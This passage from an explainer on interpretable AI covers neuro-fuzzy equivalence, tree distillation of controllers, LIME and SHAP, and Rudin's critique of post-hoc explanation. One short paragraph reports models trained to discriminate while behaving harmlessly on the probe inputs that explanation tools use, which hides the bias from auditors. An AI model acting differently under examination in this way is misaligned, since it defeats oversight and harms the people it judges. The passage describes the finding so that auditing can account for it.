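Jang and Sun's five conditions follow from these steps. The network must have one unit per rule, each rule must end in a constant, the sets within a rule must be Gaussian curves of equal width, "and" must be multiplication, and both systems must combine their results in the same way. For example, if the network sums its results without dividing by Σ βᵢ, the fuzzy system must also sum without dividing.

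The braking rules can serve as an example. Both measurements are scaled from 0 to 1, with the gap running from 10 to 50 metres and the closing speed from 0 to 10 m/s. Four units sit at the corners of this square, with output constants of 90, 40, 30 and 0 and a squared width of 0.5. At 20 metres and 6 m/s, they respond with 0.64, 0.43, 0.24 and 0.16, and the weighted average of their constants is 56%. This controller can be described exactly as either a neural network with four units or a fuzzy controller with four rules.

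Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"*, pointed out that training can spoil this correspondence. Two rules in the fuzzy controller share a single set for "short", but the network represents it with two separate units whose centres have the same gap. Training can move each centre independently, so one might end up at 8 metres and the other at 17. Translated back into rules, the controller then has two different definitions of "short", and eight fuzzy sets instead of four. Andersen and colleagues proposed keeping the centres on a grid, so that rules that share a word also share its definition. They also gave each unit a separate width for each input.

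Jang replied that the original paper concerned only how the two systems compute an output, not what happens in training, and that a fuzzy system can give each rule its own sets. Both positions are correct. The mathematics is sound when each rule has its own sets, but a driver who reads "short" in two rules will assume it means the same thing in both.

The equivalence also shows that writing a network as rules does little, on its own, to make it understandable. A radial-basis network with 200 units and 14 inputs translates into 200 rules with 14 conditions each. Unlike a TREPAN tree, the translation has perfect fidelity, but its 2,800 fuzzy sets come from training and need not match any words that people use.

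### Neuro-fuzzy systems

Neuro-fuzzy systems use the equivalence on purpose. The engineer writes a fuzzy system as a network, trains it on data and reads the result as rules. The best-known design is ANFIS, the adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system, which Jang also published in 1993. Its first layer computes membership degrees and its second multiplies them into firing strengths. The next layers apply the rules' linear formulas and average the results. In the original training method, gradient descent adjusts the fuzzy sets in small steps that reduce the error, while a Kalman filter, a standard estimation method, fits the formulas.

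Such training can pull a set away from the meaning of its word, just as tuning by a genetic algorithm can. Suppose a driver's record shows 50% braking at 20 metres and 6 m/s, where the Gaussian controller above gives 56%. To match the record by moving only the set "short", the training program has to shift the set's centre from 10 to −2.8 metres. The output is then right, but the gap that best fits "short" is negative, which means the vehicles have already collided. In practice the program would spread the correction over all the sets and constants, so each would change less. The constraints described earlier can prevent such shifts, but they leave the network fewer ways to fit the data.

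Recent designs attach such a system to a deep network. *DCNFIS* (Yeganejou, Honari and colleagues, 2023) starts with a convolutional network, the standard type for images, whose early layers turn pixels into numerical features. It replaces the final layers with a modified ANFIS that has one rule per class of image, and trains everything together. The modified ANFIS adds the logarithms of membership degrees instead of multiplying the degrees, which keeps training stable.

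They compared it with ordinary networks in ten combinations of network type and image collection, with ten runs each. Accuracy did not differ significantly in eight of them. The ordinary network was more accurate in the other two, by 0.11 points in one and by about one point (78.5% against 77.5%) in the other, which used the collection with 100 classes. Replacing the final layers with rules therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all.

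The conditions in a rule for "dress" refer to features that the convolutional layers produce, not to sleeves or length, and those layers are as opaque as before. Yeganejou and colleagues acknowledge that the direct translation into rules extends only to these features. To explain a rule to the end user, they find the most central training image in the region that the rule covers and compute its saliency map, a coloured picture that marks the pixels that affected the output most.

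One picture can't represent a varied class. The clothing collection has a class for T-shirts and other tops, whose central image is a T-shirt with sleeves. Yeganejou and colleagues picked out 32 sleeveless tops, and the system classified all but one correctly, though they look little like the central image. A customer who asked why the system recognised her sleeveless top would see the explanation for a T-shirt with sleeves.

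The pictures did help the researchers. In the maps for sandals, sneakers and boots, they noticed the faint outline of a top. It appeared because a routine preparation step subtracts the average of all images from each one, and many of the images in this collection are tops. Leaving out that step raised test accuracy by 0.4 points. The researchers could act on the explanation because they knew how the data had been prepared.

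### Distilling a controller into a tree

A controller's actions affect which situations it meets next, a difficulty that did not arise with TREPAN. If an engineer fits a tree to a network's recorded driving, the tree's small errors can lead it into situations that the network never encountered, so the tree had no examples of them to learn from.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) solves this with VIPER, a program that collects training data while the tree is in control. VIPER fits a first tree to the network's actions, then runs the tree and records the situations that arise. It adds these situations to the data, each paired with the action the network would have taken, and fits a new tree. After several rounds it keeps the best tree. Training a simpler controller to copy a network is called distillation.

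VIPER also gives more weight to situations in which a mistake would greatly reduce the reward. The weight is the difference between the network's estimate of the total reward and its estimate of the reward after the worst possible action. For a braking controller, this difference would be very large at 10 metres with the vehicles closing fast, and almost zero at 50 metres with equal speeds. The tree therefore uses its questions mainly for situations where the choice of action has a large effect. According to Bastani and colleagues, VIPER's trees are about ten times smaller than those of the method it builds on, which treats all mistakes alike.

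With fewer than 1,000 nodes, the trees played perfectly in the video game Pong, in a simplified version of it, and in balancing a pole on a cart. A thousand nodes are too many for a person to read, but Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly so that a program could check them. What it could check depended on the task:

- For simplified Pong, where the equations of motion are known, a solver can check whether the controller ever loses. It found a starting position from which the ball got past the paddle. Lengthening the paddle slightly removed the problem, and the proof then succeeded.
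- For the pole, they computed a region of starting states from which the controller returns to balance, using a polynomial approximation of the physics.
- For the original Pong, they had no equations of motion. They could check only how far a measurement can change before the controller chooses a different action.

The counterexample in simplified Pong is a good argument for such checks, because it showed a flaw in a controller that had a perfect score in play. But the repair changed the game instead of the controller, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

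Work from 2026 gives a clearer picture of what distillation costs. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks for ten simulated tasks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves, the end points where the tree names an action. Six of the results, in which a higher score is better, show the range:

| Task | Score of network | Score of tree |
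|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 500 | 488 |
| Mountain car | −101 | −102 |
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Running robot | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The trees nearly matched the networks on the simple tasks and did better on the lunar lander, perhaps because the network had adapted too closely to its training. On the last two tasks, the trees scored only about half as much as the networks. Those tasks involve robots that must coordinate several joints with finely graded forces, which even trees with a thousand leaves can't reproduce.

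Ringer and Tokic then shortened the trees. Their program removes the nodes that the controller visits least, runs the controller again and restores the nodes if the score has fallen too far. For pole balancing, six leaves were enough to maintain performance. On a continuous-control version of the lunar lander, a tree with 32 leaves scored 206, compared with 237 for the full tree. However, the scores varied by about 90 points or more in both cases.

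Removing nodes from a controller because they are rarely visited is risky. A braking rule for a child running into the road might apply once in 100,000 kilometres. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, and they restore nodes for this reason. However, this check works only if the emergency occurs in the test runs. They measured readability by counting leaves, and say that studies with users are still necessary.

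A tree can also match the network's score while controlling the machine quite differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a master's seminar project, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) distilled a pole-balancing network into a tree at most seven tests deep. They added random noise to the network's actions while recording, so that the data would include recoveries from near failure. They also gave the tree a combined measurement, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular speed, which greatly reduced the number of tests it needed.

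The tree kept the pole up in all 50 test runs. But a tree of this depth can produce at most 128 different forces, one per leaf, and it switched rapidly between pushing left and right where the network had pushed smoothly. On a real machine this would wear out the motor. Al-Tamari and Kadour also claim to have proved that the pole stays within safe limits, but they report a swing of about 0.5 radians to each side, more than twice the angle at which a run counts as a failure. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the claim is unsupported.

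### Whether the tree is in charge

VIPER replaces the network with the tree, so the tree's tests are the actual reasons for each action. If the network still chooses the actions and the tree is used only for inspection, what people learn from the tree depends on its fidelity to the network.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) keeps neural networks as the controllers and distils decision trees from them. The networks steer teams of simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a 20-by-20 grid for three targets. With five drones, trees of about 1,800 questions each chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of cases. Agreement was 78.2% when the trees could use only the drones' raw measurements, without researcher-designed features such as the distance to the nearest target.

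A program then checked the trees against 18 requirements, and they met 16, including all five on safety. The estimated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the permitted maximum of 1%. The trees failed a requirement that the team find all three targets within 200 steps at least half the time, and another about dividing up roles.

The tree and the network disagree on 2.1% of steps, which means about four different actions in a run of 200 steps. In the worst case, any of these could cause a collision. Farooq and Iqbal derive a guarantee for the network by adding 200 × 0.021 to the tree's collision probability. This gives an upper limit of 4.2, or 420%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

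They therefore ran the original networks 10,000 times in simulation and found collisions in 0.2% of runs. This result is reassuring, but it comes from the simulation rather than the proof, and it applies only to drones that start from random positions. They note that other starting positions, such as a tight cluster, could lead to different results.

A tree with 1,800 questions is not meant to be read in full. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract the parts that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes each. An auditor could study one of these fragments and ask the engineers about a suspicious threshold. A bystander hit by a drone would want to know what the network did in that one flight, and the fragment would show this only if the tree and the network had agreed at every step that mattered.

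### Features inside large networks

Researchers cannot extract trees and rules of this kind from the largest networks, such as those behind language models, so work in mechanistic interpretability tries to interpret the network's internal activity instead. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common remedy is to train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, that rewrites the activity of many units as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers name a feature after the inputs that activate it most strongly, then strengthen or suppress it to see whether the output changes as the name suggests. The name is still a person's summary of examples, so it can fit badly, just as "short" can be a poor label for a learned fuzzy set. Developers, and auditors with the right training and access to the network, can use the results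 to trace a fault or check whether the network relies on something it should ignore. A refused loan applicant would get a list of active features with labels she cannot check, and would still have to work out how they relate to her application.

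## Explaining a controller from its inputs and outputs alone

If a manufacturer keeps its controller secret, a driver, regulator or outside engineer can only feed it measurements and record what it does. Methods that need only these inputs and outputs are called model-agnostic. An early example, TREPAN, ran inputs through a neural network and fitted a decision tree to the outputs. The most widely used methods today explain one output at a time by giving each input a salience value, a number representing how much that input contributed.

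The braking controller can show what such numbers mean because anyone can check them against its known formula. Its output is 40g + 30s + 20gs, where g is the degree to which the gap is "short" and s the degree to which the closing speed is "fast". At a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 6 m/s, it brakes at 57%. Suppose an engineer can't see the formula or the rules and has to try different inputs to find out why the controller brakes at 57%.

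### A straight line around one situation

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple surrogate around a single input. The program makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the output for each, gives the closest copies the most weight and fits a linear formula. Near 20 metres and 6 m/s, the result for the braking controller is

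brake ≈ 57 − 1.3(d − 20) + 4.5(v − 6)

Each extra metre of gap lowers the braking by 1.3 points, and each extra metre per second of closing speed raises it by 4.5. The neural network that did the same job had slopes of −1.25 and 5 here, so the engineer would get nearly the same explanation for either controller.

The slopes describe what a small change in each measurement would do, but they don't show which measurement matters more. Speed seems to matter more, since its slope is 4.5 and the gap's is 1.3. But if the engineer records speed in kilometres per hour, its slope becomes 1.25, which is smaller than the gap's. She can avoid this dependence on units by dividing each measurement by its typical spread, but then the ranking depends on the traffic in which she measured the spread.

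The slopes also depend on how far from the situation she samples. If she spreads the gaps evenly from 0 to 40 metres, the slope for the gap shrinks to about −1.1, because every gap under 10 metres is fully "short" and braking doesn't increase below that distance. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat the choice of neighbourhood as one of several modelling choices that determine an explanation and that users rarely see.

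### Dividing the output among the inputs

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), published by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, divides an output among the inputs instead of measuring slopes. It uses the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory for sharing out what a group achieves. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two do, so the rule gives each party a third of the credit.

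The share of player i is

φᵢ = Σ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where n is the number of players, v(C) is what a group C achieves, and the sum runs over every group that leaves out player i. This is the average amount that player i adds if the players join one by one in random order.

For a controller, the players are the measurements, and v(C) is the output when only the measurements in C are known. A controller can't run with a measurement missing, so the program has to fill in a substitute. The simplest substitute is a fixed reference value, called a baseline. With a baseline of 50 metres and no closing speed, the engineer needs four runs:

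| Gap | Closing speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m (baseline) | 0 m/s (baseline) | 0% |
| 20 m | 0 m/s (baseline) | 30% |
| 50 m (baseline) | 6 m/s | 18% |
| 20 m | 6 m/s | 57% |

The gap adds 30 points if it changes before the speed and 39 if it changes afterwards, an average of 34.5. The speed adds 18 or 27, an average of 22.5. The two averages sum to the 57 points, with the 9 points that came from gap and speed jointly split equally between them.

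Lloyd Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Inputs that always add the same amount must get equal shares, and an input that never adds anything must get zero. If two systems' outputs are added together, each input's share of the total must equal the sum of its shares in the two systems.

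The shares depend only on the controller's outputs, so networks that are wired differently but brake identically get the same explanation, which would not happen if their units were traced. The number of runs required doubles with each added measurement, from four for two measurements to 16,384 for 14, so SHAP estimates the shares from a sample of the combinations, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes.

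### Compared with what?

The engineer chose a baseline of 50 metres. Other choices give other explanations of the same 57%:

| Baseline | Brake at baseline | Share of gap | Share of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m, 0 m/s | 0% | 34.5 | 22.5 |
| 26 m, 0 m/s | 24% | 6.9 | 26.1 |
| 10 m, 0 m/s | 40% | −11.5 | 28.5 |

The gap is the main reason for braking in the top row, a minor reason in the middle row, and a reason for braking less in the bottom row. All three rows are correct because they answer different questions. A driver who asks why the vehicle braked at all is probably comparing the situation with an open road. If she had been following steadily at 26 metres and felt a sudden jolt, she wants to know what changed, which was mostly the speed. The ranking of the inputs therefore depends on a comparison that the driver does not state and the program has to guess.

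*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the baseline heavily influences the result and that a neutral one may not exist. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) considers neutral baselines rare for tabular data, such as loan applications. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites Google's advice to use a single baseline only if it is an informative reference. An open road is an informative baseline for braking because nobody expects a vehicle to brake there. It is harder to choose a baseline for a refused loan applicant's income, which could be compared with the average income, the average among successful applicants, or the lowest income that would have been enough for approval.

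Many programs average over a set of baselines instead. Weighting the top two rows of the table equally gives 20.7 points to the gap and 24.3 to the speed. The engineer then doesn't have to pick one reference situation, but the driver sees a comparison with a mixture of situations that she may never have had in mind.

Averaging over recorded situations raises a further problem when the measurements are related. Suppose the record contains only two situations, equally often: the present one, and an open road with a gap of 50 metres and no closing speed. If the program swaps measurements independently, it tests combinations that never occurred, such as 50 metres at 6 m/s, and gives the gap 17.25 points and the speed 11.25. If it uses only combinations that did occur, a gap of 20 metres and a speed of 6 m/s always occur together, so either measurement alone predicts the 57% and each gets 14.25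 points.

By the same logic, the second method can give a share to a measurement the controller ignores, as long as that measurement is informative about one the controller uses. Sarpong and Commey conclude that reporting "the Shapley value" of an input without specifying the method leaves the quantity undetermined. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) makes the same point in its title.

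### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all of them thought the numbers from different methods could not be compared, so they did not count different numbers as a disagreement, but they expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, the order of their importance and the direction of their effect. One participant described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

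Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. Their simplest measure is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common:

agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Stricter measures of agreement between explanation methods also require the inputs to have the same rank, the same sign or both. One test used a neural network that took seven facts about a defendant and predicted the risk of reoffending that would be assigned by COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top words. LIME and SHAP agreed well on photographs when both treated patches of the image as the inputs, with a rank correlation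 of 0.90.

Sarpong and Commey argue that such a disagreement reveals something about the model only if the methods use the same baseline, neighbourhood and other choices; otherwise it reflects those choices. The braking example supports them, since its rankings conflicted even though none contained a mistake. But people need to know about the choices to resolve the conflict, and the practitioners in an online study by Krishna and colleagues mostly did not. In 86% of responses, they either relied on an arbitrary habit, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

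The freedom to choose a baseline also lets an interested party pick a convenient explanation. After a collision, a manufacturer could truthfully report that closing speed was the main reason for the braking without disclosing the baseline on which that result depends.

Developers can also deliberately make explanations misleading. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and others, who trained models to discriminate in realistic cases but behave harmlessly on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination. An outsider who can only submit inputs therefore needs some assurance that the system treats test cases like real ones.

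### Imitating a controller in motion

Salience values for a single output don't cover its consequences. Beechey and colleagues distinguish explaining an agent's behaviour from explaining its outcomes and its predictions of those outcomes. In an earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), they showed that Shapley values computed for a controller explain its decisions but not its performance. In the braking example, the closing speed may account for 22.5 points of braking, but that figure doesn't measure how much the speed affected whether the vehicle stopped in time.

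A surrogate can also fail when its actions lead to situations outside its training data, the problem that VIPER addressed for decision trees. The engineer's linear formula is accurate near 20 metres and 6 m/s, but at 50 metres with no closing speed it outputs −9% braking, while the real controller outputs 0.

In the preprint *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, Yin, Lam and Watson (2026) compare whole trajectories when fitting their surrogate, a Takagi-Sugeno-Kang fuzzy system whose rules end in linear formulas. The framework explains a controller at four scales. A "universe" surrogate covers all possible states, a "domain" surrogate covers a region of states, and a "local" surrogate covers the surroundings of one starting state. A "sample" explanation covers a single state and comes from the local surrogate.

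The framework trains a local surrogate for a starting state X₀ in three steps:

1. It fits the surrogate û to the controller u on states sampled near X₀, by minimising L_local = Σ (u(X) − û(X))². This takes up to 2,000 rounds of adjustment.
2. It mixes in states from the whole range, minimising (1 − λ)L_local + λL_universe for up to 500 rounds, so that the surrogate still works when the system moves away from X₀. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much these states count.
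3. It runs the system twice from X₀, once under the controller and once under the surrogate, and compares the two trajectories. For each measurement d, the trajectory error is the sum over time of (x_d(t) − x̂_d(t))². The program adds these errors to L_local, each with its own weight, and makes up to 50 more rounds of adjustment.

The optional third step needs more than the controller's inputs and outputs. The program has to solve the machine's equations of motion, so the engineer must know them or have a good simulator.

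The framework combines several local surrogates to explain a larger region. It can average them with fixed weights or use fuzzy rules to vary the weights across that region.

### From the surrogate to reasons

The framework reports two things to the user. One is a list of rules in which a single typical output replaces each linear formula. The other is a salience value for each measurement, which is the average of its coefficients in the rules, weighted by how strongly the rules fire on M sampled states:

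salience of x_d = (1/M) Σₘ Σₙ ωₙ(Xₘ) aₙ_d

Here aₙ_d is the coefficient of measurement x_d in rule n, and ωₙ(Xₘ) is that rule's share of the total firing strength in state Xₘ. This formula can miss an influence completely. The four braking rules end in constants, so all their coefficients are zero. A surrogate with these four rules would imitate the braking controller perfectly, yet the gap and the closing speed would both have a salience of zero, because they affect the output only through the firing strengths, whose changes the formula ignores. Training would probably produce rules with nonzero coefficients, but the salience would still depend on how much of the controller's behaviour was represented by the surrogate's fuzzy sets and how much by its linear formulas.

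The list of rules does not have this weakness. Yin and colleagues applied the framework to a controller that keeps a pendulum upright on a cart. When the pendulum swings in the negative direction, the rules give a typical force between −21,317 and −16,016, depending on the angle. When both speed and angle are near zero, it is only −325. A reader can see from the rules that the controller responds mainly to the speed of the swing and adjusts the force according to the angle.

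### How well the surrogates imitated a pendulum controller

Yin and colleagues tested each kind of surrogate around 50 starting states of the pendulum. The force error is the typical difference from the controller's force (root mean square) on states near the starting point. The other two columns compare the trajectories:

| Surrogate | Force error | Angle error | Angular speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
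| Universe | 102.6 | 0.0228 | 0.0095 |
| Local, after step 1 | 5.0 | 0.0247 | 0.0095 |
| Local, after step 2 | 8.2 | 0.0034 | 0.0018 |
| Local, after step 3 | 2.5 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| Domain, fixed weights | 11.9 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| Domain, fuzzy rules | 1.6 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

After step 1, the local surrogate matched the controller's forces about twenty times more closely than the universe surrogate did, but it reproduced the swing slightly less well. Step 2 made the forces near the start less accurate but cut the angle error by a factor of seven. An engineer who checked only the accuracy of individual forces would therefore have chosen the version that reproduces the swing less well.

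The experiment is good evidence that the two kinds of fidelity can differ, but the task was easy for the framework. The pendulum has two measurements, and the controller being explained was itself fuzzy, which suits a fuzzy surrogate. The universe surrogate's error was already only a few per cent of the typical local forces, which ranged from about 3,400 to 7,700.

### A robot among obstacles

The second test used a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without hitting three obstacles. Its controller, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, takes 14 numbers as input, mostly coordinates. Yin and colleagues explained the controller using five features they designed by hand instead of these inputs: the distance and angle to the target, the distance and angle to the nearest obstacle, and the robot's speed. The output they explained was how sharply the robot turns,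 measured as the absolute difference between its wheel speeds.

These features make the explanations easier to read but limit what they can reveal. For example, if the controller swerved because of the second-nearest obstacle, no explanation using these features could include that reason. The surrogate also doesn't determine whether the robot turns left or right, so it could not drive the robot. The framework's harder test therefore lacks the comparison of trajectories that distinguishes the framework.

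On each of four maps, Yin and colleagues explained the controller in 100 local regions and compared their method with SHAP, LIME and a fourth method, MAPLE. The R² score in the table measures how well a surrogate reproduces the controller's output, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Faithfulness is the correlation between the salience values and the estimated effects of the features, with its standard deviation across the 100 regions:

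| Map | R², XCF | R², LIME | Faithfulness, XCF | Faithfulness, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.62 ± 0.11 | 0.54 ± 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.67 ± 0.09 | 0.58 ± 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.61 ± 0.16 | 0.59 ± 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.66 ± 0.07 | 0.54 ± 0.17 |

The fuzzy surrogates fit far better than LIME's linear ones, but they are far more flexible. With three fuzzy sets for each of five features, a full rule base has 243 rules, each with its own formula, while LIME uses a single formula. Even so, the surrogates do not account for between a fifth and a quarter of the variation in how sharply the robot turns.

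The advantage in faithfulness is smaller. On map 3 it is 0.02, which could easily be chance. On the other maps it ranges from about 0.08 to 0.12. The 100 regions averaged are not independent, because they lie in clusters around five points on each map. If they were independent, a difference of 0.08 to 0.12 would be convincing. The scores vary so widely that SHAP must often have done better in individual regions.

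The scores are also indirect, because Yin and colleagues estimated the features' effects instead of running the controller. They used kernel regression, which averages known outputs at nearby points. A different measure might also have changed the order. Sarpong and Commey report a study in which the method that came first on one measure of faithfulness often came last on another.

To show how their explanations can be used, Yin and colleagues imagine an engineer who wonders why the robot suddenly turned away from its target. While the robot passes the obstacle, the angles to the obstacle and to the target have salience values of 0.074 and 0.071, and the two distances have less than 0.01 each. Afterwards, the value for the angle to the obstacle drops to 0.001, and the distance and angle to the target have the highest values, at 0.060 and 0.043. The engineer concludes that the controller prioritizes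 avoiding a collision and then returns to the target.

The second half of this conclusion fits the numbers well, but the first half is doubtful because the target's angle mattered almost as much as the obstacle's during the turn. The researchers had also divided the path into an obstacle phase and a target phase before computing any explanation. A language model can turn the explanations into a written report, but no real engineer took part in either test, so the experiments don't show whether the explanations would help anyone.

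### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that, for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, designers should build models that people can read instead of building a black box and a separate model to explain it.

Her central argument is that explanations "must be wrong," because an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model, and nobody would then need the original. If an explanation agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has no reason to trust the explanation in any given case.

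Rudin also argues that matching outputs isn't enough, since the explanation may rely on different inputs. In her example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race played a part in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate that used race could still predict the scores well, but it would give a defendant a false reason for their score.

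She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, she writes, complex and simple models often don't differ significantly in accuracy. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data, while interpretable results led to larger improvements by exposing errors in the data. She reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

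The argument about fidelity is strong against surrogates that stand in for a whole system, but it doesn't cover every explanation, because one can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, the Shapley shares of 34.5 and 22.5 points are exactly right for the stated baseline, though they couldn't replace the controller.

Rudin's conclusion follows when there is an exact and readable explanation of the whole system, as with the four rules extracted from the small braking network. The engineer could replace the network with those rules.

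Rudin's claim about accuracy holds for some controllers but so far not for others. Short evolved formulas balanced a pole as well as neural networks did, but when Ringer and Tokic distilled a two-legged walking robot's controller into a tree, the tree scored less than half as much as the original. Rudin limits her claim to data with meaningful features, and a few rules may not be enough to coordinate a robot's joint angles. If five features are enough to explain the Turtlebot's steering, an engineer could test the claim by trying to build a readable controller from them and seeing how well it drives.

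Defenders of separate explanations mostly reply that Rudin expects the wrong thing of them. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that local explanations can reveal patterns that a global account misses, and that human experts' accounts of their own judgements have similar flaws. It proposes that researchers validate such explanations empirically and state their limits, as scientists do with other imperfect instruments.

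This is reasonable for engineers, who can run more tests when an explanation looks odd. A patient or a defendant usually gets one explanation and cannot test it. Even *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) acknowledges a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for models that had never been trained.

Rudin's remedy is also available only to those who design or buy the system. She concedes that companies profit from keeping their models secret and sees policy as the only way around this. Until policy changes, outsiders have to work with inputs and outputs.

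In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter standard for that situation. They keep a single rule-based surrogate for as long as the system is in use, and it must agree with every recorded decision. When a new decision contradicts it, a program revises the rules and documents the change. Different users then get their explanations from the same surrogate, which removes one source of contradictions. A driver could rely on the surrogate to match the braking in every recorded situation, but it might still predict the wrong braking in the next one. Müller and colleagues also do not claim that its rules are the controller's own reasons.

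## Explanation interfaces: from computed reasons to an answer the user can follow

An explanation interface has to turn rules, decision trees or salience values into an answer for a particular user. To design a good one, engineers need to know what people want when they ask for a reason, which philosophers and psychologists have studied in detail.

### What people ask when they ask why

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews social science research on how people explain things to each other. He criticises most work on explainable AI for relying on the researchers' intuition about what makes a good explanation. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), a summary of the review, perhaps its most important result is that why-questions are contrastive. A person who asks "Why P?" usually means "Why P rather than Q?", where Q, the foil, is what she expected to happen but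 often leaves unsaid.

A contrastive question can be easier to answer than a general one. *Explainable AI* credits this point to Lipton, who argued that the explainer only has to know what differs between the two cases and can ignore the causes they share. If the driver had been following at a steady 20 metres, then felt the braking rise from 30% to 57% and asked why it rose, "Because you are now closing at 6 metres per second" would be a full answer. It can omit the gap, which was just as short before.

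The foil plays the same role as the baseline in SHAP. A program could use the braking from a few seconds earlier as the foil, or ask the driver what she expected.

People also rarely want every cause. *XAI-P-T* (2020) describes explaining as generating possible causes, selecting some and evaluating the result. In lecture slides, Miller (2020) illustrates selection with a passage by the philosopher N. R. Hanson about a death on the road. A physician might give the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, and a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes. All three can be right, and which one to mention depends on who is asking and why.

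Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021), in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, drew on 222 papers to collect the questions that researchers expect users to ask. These questions include what the system would do if conditions changed, why one recommendation ranks above the others, and how to tell the system that it was wrong. But Eiband and colleagues point out that researchers did not always get the questions from actual users, so the collection partly reflects what designers imagine users would ask.

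### Programs that recited their rules

In the 1970s and 1980s, expert systems applied hand-written rules to problems such as choosing an antibiotic. Some could answer "Why?" by printing the rule they were applying. One rule in MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford, excluded tetracycline for children under eight. The drug can permanently stain growing teeth, but the rule did not include this reason, so a doctor could not learn it from the printout.

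Helmut Horacek, in a paper in the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Explainable Computational Intelligence*, writes that simple explanations in expert systems gave unexpectedly poor results, even though rule-based reasoning is one of the easiest kinds to explain. He mainly blames a lack of understanding of what people expect from an explanation and what they can infer for themselves. A later project, Explainable Expert Systems, did better by building the knowledge needed for explanations into the system from the start. Horacek doubts this would work for methods whose reasoning is less like a person's.

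He requires the content of an explanation to address the purpose of the question, use terms the audience knows, and have the right level of detail. A printout of the four braking rules with their firing strengths fails all three requirements if the driver wants to know why the braking has just increased. It includes rules that have little to do with the increase, uses terms she has never heard, and is too detailed for someone who is driving.

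Using terms that users know can conflict with keeping a model compact. Horacek describes a 1977 experiment in which a program learned decision trees for a chess ending with two kings and a pawn. A tree built from the positions of the pieces was compact, but players found it obscure. When the researchers steered the program towards concepts that players use, such as the opposition of the kings, the tree was less efficient but much easier to understand. An interface that only rewords the compact tree cannot achieve this, because that tree does not contain the players' concepts.

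In Horacek's comparison of methods, rules can have the wrong level of detail, decision trees often lack familiar concepts, and almost nothing in a neural network can be put into words except its inputs and outputs. For networks, he suggests rerunning the system on similar cases to find out which differences matter, roughly as LIME and SHAP do.

### From numbers to a sentence

Programs that write text from data commonly choose the content, plan its order, and then word the sentences, a sequence Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale set out in a 2000 textbook. Alonso and Mencar combine this sequence with fuzzy systems that interpret the data. Their framework takes four inputs: the goal of the message, a model of the user, a source of knowledge about the subject, and a record of earlier messages to that user.

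For the braking controller, the goal might be to explain the present braking to a driver with no technical training who has not yet asked anything. The steps could then look like this:

| Step | Material | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Choose content | 30 points from the gap, 18 from the closing speed, 9 from both together | mention both measurements, leave out the rules |
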